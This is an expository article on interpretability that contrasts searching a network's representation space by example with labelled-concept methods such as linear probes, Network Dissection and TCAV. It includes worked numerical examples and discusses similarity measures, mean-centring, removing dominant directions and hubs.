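# Probing neural network representations by example, without predefined concept labels

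## Two ways to ask what a network represents

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Neural networks can translate text, read medical scans and write software, but their builders cannot tell from these numbers alone how a network produced a given output. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned, in terms a person can follow. Much of it studies representations, the intermediate results that a network computes between input and output.

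An analyst can examine a representation in two broad ways. The first is to list concepts, have people mark which inputs show each one, and test whether the network's intermediate results separate the marked inputs from the rest. The second is to pick a single example and look at which other inputs the network places close to it. The first way gives more precise answers, but only about the listed concepts. Starting from an example might reveal something the analyst hadn't thought to list, though this is harder to establish than it sounds.

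### One word in one sentence

Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, receives the sentence "The river burst its bank after the storm." The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it, so that some way up the stack the vector at "bank" also depends on "river" and "burst". (The storm comes too late to matter, because models of this kind read from left to right.)

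An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input, word or image region. In "She paid the money into the bank", the word "bank" starts from the same vector as before but ends up with a different activation because the preceding words differ.

An activation made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the space that holds all the activations of one layer is that layer's representation space. Its axes come without labels. What an analyst can measure straight away is how the points lie relative to one another, and a common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

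cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To search from a query example, such as "bank" in the river sentence, the analyst also needs a search corpus, which is a collection of activations stored with their contexts. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built one by running about 3,900 documents through Gemma-2-9B, a language model with public weights. They recorded the activation at every token position at one layer, near layer 32, and stored each activation with the 64 tokens on either side, giving 26 million pairs of activation and context. The query example's nearest neighbours are the stored items whose activations are most similar to its own.

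The neighbours might be passages about levees and flooded fields, which would suggest that the layer represents something about rivers or floods. Or they might be other nouns that follow "its", whatever the subject, in which case the layer's similarities at that point would have more to do with grammar. The analyst does not have to choose between these possibilities before looking.

### A question that needs a concept and a question that needs an example

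Here, a concept is a property that some inputs share and that a person could in principle recognise or name, such as being about floods, being a plural noun, or sounding like a contract. The older and better-developed question about representations is "Is concept C represented here?" The analyst must already have C in mind to ask it. People label inputs for the presence or absence of C to create a labelled concept dataset. The analyst then uses this dataset to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation at a given layer. A good score means that information about C is available at that layer. The probe cannot report on anything else, because its only outputs are "C" and "not C".

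An analyst can ask "What else does the network treat like this?" without first choosing a concept C. The analyst starts with one interesting or puzzling input, and the answer is a list of other inputs. Someone then has to read the list and guess what the inputs have in common.

That last step is the usual objection to using examples as explanations. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations into four types and ranks examples lowest in explanatory power, below scores that credit parts of the input, accounts of what individual neurons or layers stand for, and logical rules. The ranking is based on explicitness, since a rule can be read directly, whereas an implicit explanation is incomplete until a person interprets it. This seems right as a ranking of explicitness, but the incompleteness is useful for discovery because a list of neighbours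 can contain evidence of a property that nobody named in advance.

Analysts still rely on their own vocabulary when they interpret a method's output. They see floods in a list of passages because they know what floods are, and a property they have no word for may look like noise. An unanticipated concept is one that the analyst had not specified before looking at the output. It may be an ordinary concept and need not be new to humanity.

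### From pneumonia patients to word vectors

The idea of answering with examples predates modern deep learning. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted whether patients would die of pneumonia, and proposed explaining its predictions with past cases. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the procedure. For a new patient, the system measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the activation of the network's hidden layer, which sits between input and output, and the activation for every patient in the training data. The closest patients serve as the explanation. Caruana's group gave no detailed results on how well this worked and ran no user trials.

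A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published a related idea the same year. They estimated how heavily the network relied on each input feature, then used those estimates to weight the features when searching the original inputs for similar cases. Their method compares patients by their recorded features, with the network supplying only the weights, whereas Caruana's compares them by what the network computed. Keane and Kenny note that few people followed Caruana's approach in the next two decades, perhaps because it seemed less transparent. A doctor can check that two patients have similar ages and blood pressures, but their closeness in a hidden layer doesn't show how they are alike.

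Meanwhile, language researchers were using neighbour lists to study what a network had learned in general, rather than to explain a single prediction. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) prints the ten nearest neighbours of the same six words in two networks. The first was trained only on labelled sentences, to work out who did what to whom. Its neighbours for "France" begin with "persuade", "faw" and "blackstock". The second was trained on about 631 million words of unlabelled Wikipedia text, to score real passages above passages whose middle word had been replaced. In that network, "France" is near Austria, Belgium and Germany, "reddish" is near "greenish", and "Xbox" is near "PlayStation". Because the query words are the same, the difference must come from the networks and their training. A neighbour list can therefore show what a network has failed to learn as well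 as what it has learned.

One column of that second table illustrates how search by example might reveal a category the analyst did not anticipate. The neighbours of "megabits" include "octets" and "baud", as expected, but also "carats" and "amperes", so the grouping looks like units of measurement in general. An analyst who had trained a probe for units of data might well have got a good score without noticing the wider category. However, six query words are only an illustration, and the work was not designed to test for unexpected groupings.

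Word2vec, a fast method that a team at Google published in 2013, made such lists familiar to far more people. It learns a word's vector from the words that tend to appear nearby. Each word in the vocabulary gets only one vector, so the two senses of "bank" share one. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) says the software came with a tool that lists the closest words to any word the user types in. It also notes that these neighbours are sometimes rare words that most people would not know. Such words can be surprising in a way, but they can still belong to a familiar concept.

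In the word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) note that earlier papers typically showed a table of words with their most similar words and left readers to judge it by intuition. They point out that it is easy to show that France is similar to Italy. For a harder test, they chose fourteen kinds of relation, such as country to capital and adjective to adverb, and built 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions from hand-made lists of word pairs. The vectors answer a question like "what is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?" correctly only if the nearest word to biggest − big + small is exactly "smallest". This gave researchers a score for comparing methods, but the test again relied on a list of relations drawn up in advance, and the score did not cover any other kind.

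In a companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) returned to reading neighbours by hand. They looked up uncommon words in their own vectors and in three older sets. In their vectors, the neighbours of "Redmond" were two spellings of Redmond, Washington, and then Microsoft. "Havel" was near the Czech president's full name and the Velvet Revolution, and "graffiti" was near "spray paint" and "taggers". The older sets put "graffiti" near "cheesecake", "gunfire" and "anaesthetics". They suggest that the difference comes partly from training on about 30 billion words, a hundred to a thousand times more than was usual.

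They also plotted countries and their capitals and found the pairs arranged in a regular pattern, although the network was never explicitly trained on what a capital city is. People often cite results like this as discoveries made without labels. That is true of the training, but the researchers already had the concept in mind when they chose to plot countries and capitals, so by the definition above it was anticipated.

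Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the general practice as "explanation by example". After training, one can use the hidden-layer activations to find any input's k nearest neighbours and report them alongside the prediction. A tumour's classification as malignant, for example, would be explained by showing other tumours that produce similar activations in the model. Lipton credits the idea to Caruana's group and includes the word2vec neighbour lists as another use of it, although the two had rather different aims. Caruana's group used neighbours to justify a prediction to a doctor, while the word2vec team used them to show researchers what the training had produced.

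Lipton classes all of this as post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without describing its mechanism, and warns that such explanations can be both plausible and misleading. He asks researchers to state a clear objective and then show evidence that their form of interpretation meets it. Finding concepts nobody had specified is a clear objective for search by example, but a persuasive-looking table of neighbours is not enough to show that the search has met it.

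### Where the phrase comes from

The term "query by example" has also been used outside interpretability. Zloof (1975), in *Query-by-Example*, used it for a database language for people who could not program. The user fills in a sample row in an empty table, and the system returns the records that fit. The sample row is a pattern with blanks, and the system does not use similarity to find matches.

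Image retrieval is more closely related to probing by example. In *The QBIC System* (1995), Flickner, Sawhney and colleagues at IBM objected that keyword search ties users to the vocabulary somebody chose and gives them no way to ask for images similar to a given one. Their system let users submit a sample picture or a sketch, and ranked the collection by similarity in colour, texture and shape. It left people to judge what the images meant. A drawn fish would retrieve fish-shaped objects, but finding all the pictures of fish was, they said, a much harder problem. Their objection to keywords applies directly to labelled concept lists, but their approach to measuring similarity doesn't suit the study of a network's representations. They designed their measure to approximate human perception, whereas an analyst searching a representation space wants the network's own measure, including where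 it differs from a person's.

### The labels that remain

"Without labels" is ambiguous because class labels differ from concept labels. A class label is the answer a network learns to give for an input, such as "robin" for a photograph. A concept label marks a property of the input, such as "red breast". Training a bird classifier requires thousands of class labels but no concept labels.

Prototype networks fall in this gap. They classify an input by comparing it, or parts of it, with prototypes, which are points in representation space that the network has learned or stored. They need class labels but not concept labels. The classes still influence what the prototypes can represent. For example, training a network to tell robins from blackbirds encourages it to keep features that differ between the two, but does little to encourage it to keep features they share. Zhang and colleagues would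 call a prototype network "active" because it changes the network's design before training, and a neighbour search "passive" because it works on an existing network.

| Method | Labels that someone must supply first | Who puts the concept into words |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Concept labels on the training inputs | The analyst, before training the probe |
| Search by example | None for the search itself | Whoever reads the neighbours |
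| Prototype network | Class labels | Whoever looks at the prototypes |
| Clusters (groups of activations that lie close together) | None | A person or a language model, afterwards |
| Sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary of directions) | None | A person or a language model, afterwards |
| Activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about an activation) | Training questions with answers, some about labelled properties such as sentiment and topic | The oracle, in its answer |

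Language models now do much of the naming in the clustering and autoencoder rows, which people used to do, so the wording of the prompt matters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) shows a language model the tokens in a cluster, with a few example sentences, and asks for a label of two to six words that doesn't merely say "unknown concept". That restriction is sensible if the aim is a readable catalogue, but it also means that a cluster whose members share nothing a person would recognise still gets a recognisable name. Anyone looking for unanticipated concepts would most want those clusters flagged.

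How much harm a bad name does depends on how it is used. The same researchers use the names for inspection and for matching examples, but do not supply them to two of the classifiers in their study. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, a language model writes a short description of each of 36,864 autoencoder features, based on 16 passages collected for that feature. The software then groups the features by how similar their descriptions are, so a feature with a poor description ends up in the wrong part of the map.

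## Testing for concepts on a labelled list

Choosing concept names before looking at any activations avoids the risk of mislabelling them afterwards. Linear probes, Network Dissection and TCAV all work this way. A linear probe tests the whole activation at a layer, Network Dissection tests single units, and TCAV tests whether a concept affects the network's output.

### Linear probes and control tasks

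Suppose an analyst wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries information about parts of speech. People have already tagged every word in a set of sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. The analyst sets some of the sentences aside and trains a linear probe on the rest. For each word, the probe computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation **a** and picks the tag with the highest score. Training changes these weights but not the language model's. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on the sentences set aside.

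A probe's accuracy may be high because the layer represents parts of speech, or only because the layer lets the probe recognise each word and learn from the labels that "table" is usually a noun. To distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random tag from the 45 in use and kept it the same in every sentence, so "table" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

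They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language network, using a linear probe and a more flexible probe with one hidden layer. For comparison, they also passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network.

| Activations from | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
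| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Accuracy alone hardly distinguishes layer 2 of ELMo from an untrained network. The hidden-layer probe on layer 1 got 97.3% of the real tags right, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate but less selective than probes on layer 2, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that they rely more on recognising individual words.

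Success on a control task isn't due only to the probe, because each random tag is determined by the word's identity, which the network does represent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its probe scored 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes or layers than for measuring how much of a score is genuine.

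Analysts can also design the control around a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat that control, with an average AUROC 0.28 higher for one model and 0.26 higher for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

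### Network Dissection

A probe uses all the numbers in an activation together. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead examined individual units in image classifiers. Each unit is one filter in a layer, and for each image it produces a coarse map of where and how strongly it responds.

They first built Broden, a dataset that merges several existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's leg carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The matching then goes as follows:

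1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either, adding up over the dataset.

The last figure is the intersection over union, or IoU. If a unit marks 200 pixels, people labelled 300 as "lamp", and 100 pixels are in both regions, the two regions together cover 400 pixels and the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when its IoU exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that has the highest IoU.

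An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, but "Network Dissection" reports that changing it affects the number of detectors in each network and not the networks' ranking. The study also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most excited each unit, using only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few concepts simple enough to describe early units.

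Another experiment randomly rotated the representation space of one layer. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though the network gives exactly the same outputs if its next step reverses the rotation. Single units in that network therefore match listed concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do. A nearest-neighbour search would return the same results after the rotation, because rotation preserves all distances and angles.

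### TCAV with numbers

Neither method shows that the network uses a concept to reach its answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It might be used to test whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

The analyst collects a set of images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector **v** is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side. In a layer with only two units, the boundary might be the line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this line and has length 5, so **v** = (0.6, 0.8).

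Next, the analyst takes photographs of zebras and computes, for each one, the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise if each number in the activation increased slightly. Its dot product with **v** is the directional derivative:

S = ∇(zebra score) · **v**

If S is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. The table shows this calculation for five invented photographs, first with **v** and then with **v′** = (0.28, 0.96), which the analyst might get by repeating the procedure with different random images.

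| Photograph | Gradient | S with **v** | S with **v′** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.52 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The score drops because photograph 2's value was close to zero and changed sign. The score uses only signs, so photograph 2's 0.2 had counted as much as photograph 1's 2.0. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports the same effect in real networks. The variance of the concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. The paper attributes this largely to borderline inputs like photograph 2. For a stable score, it recommends averaging several runs with modest batches rather than doing one run with a large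 batch.

The significance test also uses repeated runs. A classifier will return some vector even if the "concept" images are random, so one score means little. Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, each time against a new random batch, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. If five runs for stripes give 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The standard error is then 0.11/√5 ≈ 0.049, so t = (0.72 − 0.5)/0.049 ≈ 4.5 and p ≈ 0.011. Kim and colleagues correct for two hypotheses, which halves the usual limit of 0.05 to 0.025, so the result for stripes is still significant.

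The test shows that the mean score reliably differs from 0.5, but the difference may be very small. With 500 runs and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.005, so a mean score of 0.52 would also pass. The test also varies only the random images. If every striped image happens to show an animal, all 500 vectors will mix stripes with animals, and the test won't detect it. The value of 0.5 is also an assumption. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the average score of vectors fitted to random image sets.

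### What the labels buy

The analyst has to state a hypothesis, which testing can reject. In one layer, "dotted" got a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the significance test. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using the signs that doctors look for as concepts. For the mildest grade of disease, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. The result could be interpreted because doctors had already specified which signs belonged to which grade.

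Labels also make it possible to measure a probe's error rate. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used probes on four language models to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance matters. The best environmental probe was right 95.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus one percentage point, and the best governance probe was right about 86% of the time. The probes beat asking the model in all twelve combinations of model and topic, and they were more accurate than concept vectors from a rival method. A comparable figure can't be calculated from a list of neighbours alone, because there is no right answer to score the list against.

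Because the labels stay the same for every network, results can be compared between models. Bau and colleagues used Broden to compare networks with different designs and training. Networks trained to recognise scenes had a larger number of distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never receives colour as input.

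### How much depends on the dataset

An error rate applies only to the dataset that produced it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the concepts most associated with the class "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. When they repeated Network Dissection on 123 units, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

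The concept vectors also differed between the two datasets. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector on each dataset. Both sets detected their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the content of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

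The way classifiers work may also contribute. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, in medical images, which let them measure a concept's true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without it. A classifier's normal separated the two groups better than the difference between the groups' average activations, but the difference of averages was closer to the true direction. A classifier will use any direction that reduces the overlap between groups, including directions unrelated to the concept. Two classifiers can therefore both detect "ceiling" well and still point in different directions.

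More recent papers also find that probes can perform worse on new data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that separate true medical statements from false ones. They still worked well when the writing style or medical specialty changed, but their AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.21 on statements from a different collection. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' writing proficiency lost 38% of their performance on unfamiliar collections, apparently because they had picked up on language and topic. Probes seem to transfer more easily to related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on two successors of the original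 model, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Correlations in the data can even make a concept look important to a network that was never trained on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope lens in view. They then added a lens to test images, mostly those of melanoma. As they strengthened the link between lens and melanoma, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The probe could detect the lens because it was in the test images, but the network could not have learned to rely on it.

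TCAV has this problem too, even though it measures effects on the output. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using redness. TCAV still gave "red" a high score for that class, because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. Nicolson and colleagues also found cases where the score for one concept indicated opposite effects at neighbouring layers. Comparing the vectors of related concepts, and testing several layers, would expose many of these errors.

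### From a few examples to a full taxonomy

Labelling takes time and expertise. Three experts had to label 2,000 company-report sentences for each topic, and Broden required pixel-level outlines of hundreds of kinds of object. TCAV needs much less labelling. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, which was enough to show that a network's score for "dumbbell" depended more on arms than on the other concepts they tried. The user decides what counts as an example, and the concept doesn't have to appear in any existing dataset.

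Probes can work with even fewer positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. On spam, adding 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives raised the average AUROC of their five best probe types by 0.045, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. This advantage disappeared with 50 or more positives. They note that spam is an easy concept for current language models, so subtler concepts may well need more examples.

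Supervision therefore ranges from one example to a complete annotated taxonomy. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a similar range for networks designed to reason through concepts, where more labels give people more control over what the concepts mean and fewer labels save effort. A search by example is near the unlabelled end. It differs from a small probe mainly in having no negative examples, which do much to determine what a concept means. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for the signs of melanoma with random skin images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60% to 75%.

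### Concepts that are not on the list

Adding more labels does not help with a concept that nobody listed. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Sometimes the unit gets the nearest available name, as when their method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Which concept a unit matches can surprise the analyst, but the concept is always one already on the list. Many concepts could be missing from the list, because most clusters of language-model activations match no standard linguistic category.

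A longer list would miss less, but people struggle to use long lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people images with lists of concepts to tick off. With 8 concepts, people recognised 72% of those present, and with 32 they recognised 57%. Participants also guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. Those given 8 concepts were right 65% of the time, and those given ten example images per class were right 60%. The spread between participants was much larger than that difference, and those with examples took about a third less time per image.

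One experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to discovery. They fitted a concept vector to photographs of chief executives, then ranked pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up business suits. They had not labelled "suit" as a concept, but found it by looking at the highest-ranked images, much as someone reads a list of neighbours. They suggest using concept vectors in this way to uncover biases in the example images.

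Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, estimates how much a list leaves out. It considers all the listed concepts together and assigns a share of the variation in a layer's activations to each concept and another to the network's target classes. The remainder is variation that nothing on the list explains. In the microscope test, ICON correctly assigned less than 1% to the lens. A large remainder may mean that the network has learned a concept missing from the list, or that it represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. The analyst has to examine the inputs to find out which.

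## How a search by example works

When a labelled list leaves part of an activation unexplained, a search by example is one way to choose which inputs to look at. The analyst picks a layer and a word or image region to use as the query, and stores the activations of a search corpus. The analyst then corrects the activations for whatever they all share, ranks them by similarity to the query, and reads the closest ones in context. The network stays the same, but each of these choices can change which neighbours rank highest.

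### The layer, the query and the corpus

There is no standard layer to search, and the best one depends partly on how the analyst produces the query. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how similar the activations of common nouns were in eight language models, then compared these similarities with the models' own answers in word-association tests. The two agreed best about 30% of the way through the layers when a noun's activation came from a short prompt, such as a question about its meaning, and at about 72% when it was an average over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun. Averaging also mixes a word's senses, so an averaged activation for "bank" would combine the riverbank and the financial institution.

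The corpus matters just as much, because a search can only return what is in it. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that their 3,900 documents included very little legal writing. When they searched with activations from summaries of bills in the US Congress, no nearby activation captured what the bills were about. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this without retraining. Had they not tried this, an analyst might have concluded that the model represents bills poorly.

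### Three measures of similarity

The usual measures for comparing two activations **a** and **b** with n numbers each are:

- Euclidean distance: d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)
- Dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ
- Cosine similarity, as before: (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), the dot product divided by both lengths

Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length. Cosine similarity ignores length, while the dot product rewards it. The three can disagree completely, as in this invented example with the query (2, 1):

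| Candidate | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (4, 2) | 2.24 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Q = (2, 2) | 1.00 | 6 | 0.95 |
| R = (9, 0) | 7.07 | 18 | 0.89 |

Q is the nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance, R by dot product and P by cosine similarity. All three measures give the same ranking if the analyst first scales every vector to length 1, because the dot product then equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

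*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen measures on nineteen networks that turn text into vectors. It scored each measure by how well its ranking of sentence pairs agreed with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. On unscaled vectors the dot product did worst, and Euclidean distance was never better than cosine on average. These scores don't show whether a measure reflects how the network uses its activations.

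### Subtracting the mean

The activations of one layer often have a large component in common, which can distort cosine similarity. Suppose that the average activation in the corpus is (10, 0, 0), and compare two candidates with a query before and after subtracting that average:

| | Activation | Cosine with query | Activation minus mean | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (10, 2, 0) | | (0, 2, 0) | |
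| Candidate A | (10, 0, 1) | 0.976 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Candidate B | (10, 6, 0) | 0.942 | (0, 6, 0) | 1 |

A has a higher raw score than B. All three vectors point mostly along the first axis, and B scores lower only because its larger second coordinate tilts it further from that axis. But B differs from the average in the same way as the query, while A differs in an unrelated way, so subtracting the mean (centring) reverses the ranking.

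Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every point by the same vector. A is 2.24 from the query and B is 4, both before and after centring. To rank B above A, an analyst has to centre the activations and also use a measure that ignores their length.

The shared component can be very large in real networks. In GPT-2, an early language model, Parupudi found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random pairs of sentences. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an even higher figure for Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from one word to the next. Its final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs for each token instead gives 0.453, so the size of the shared component depends on which vector the analyst takes from the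 model.

Raw scores are also hard to compare between models. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the activations for different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A neighbour with a score of 0.8 would therefore be unusually close in the Llama or Mistral model but ordinary in the Pythia model. Schiekiera and colleagues, Balasubramanian and Feizi, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) all subtract the mean before comparing activations.

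### Removing dominant directions

After centring, the activations may still vary much more in a few directions than in the others, a property called anisotropy. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied this in word2vec and several other sets of word vectors. Much of the variation was in about eight of 300 dimensions, and the top two components largely reflected how common a word was. Two rare words could therefore look similar just because both were rare. Their remedy, all-but-the-top, has three steps:

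1. Subtract the mean from every vector.
2. Compute the principal components **u**₁, **u**₂, and so on.
3. Project out the first D of them, which turns each centred vector **v** into **v** − (**u**₁ · **v**)**u**₁ − … − (**u**_D · **v**)**u**_D.

As a rule of thumb, they set D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or three for vectors of 300 numbers. They then checked how well cosine similarity matched people's ratings of word pairs, using two sets of vectors and seven collections of ratings. The match improved in 13 of the 14 combinations, by 2.3% on average. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to word activations from transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models.

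In Parupudi's experiment on nineteen networks, removing the top ten components helped the nine in which a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance (41% in GPT-2). In these nine, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing the components also eliminated 87% of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the other ten networks, removing the top components slightly lowered the correlation, by 0.014, because those components held useful information.

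Balasubramanian and Feizi remove the top components from the query but not from the stored activations. This works for ranking by dot product, because the stored activations' values in the removed directions then add nothing to the product. With cosine similarity, those values would still count towards the length of each stored activation.

Removing a dominant direction may also remove the concept the analyst would have found. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) examines a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The top 50 components hold 47% of the variance for toxic text and 40% for safe text, and 28 components hold 90% of what separates the two. Mu and Viswanath's rule would remove about 41 components from a model of this size, and much of the difference between toxic and safe text could go with them. In *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), masking a single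 dimension of a language model's activations cut its accuracy on algebra questions by as much as 26%. Such a dimension need not coincide with a principal component, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a few outsized directions are noise.

Some researchers do the opposite and keep only the dominant directions. *time2time* (2025) compares a forecasting model's activations for market crashes and calm periods, using only the top 20 components. The two groups separate clearly with 20 components but blur with 30 or more, because the extra components reflect details of particular moments. The researchers already knew they wanted to separate crashes from calm. Someone looking for an unanticipated concept doesn't know which directions it occupies, so it is probably safest to run the search with several settings and read all the lists.

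### Hubs and how to read the results

Some items, called hubs, turn up as neighbours of almost everything. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) identify hubs by computing N_k(x), the number of items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k(x) over all items is k, so with k = 10 an item appears in ten neighbour lists on average. They call an item a hub if it appears in at least 100.

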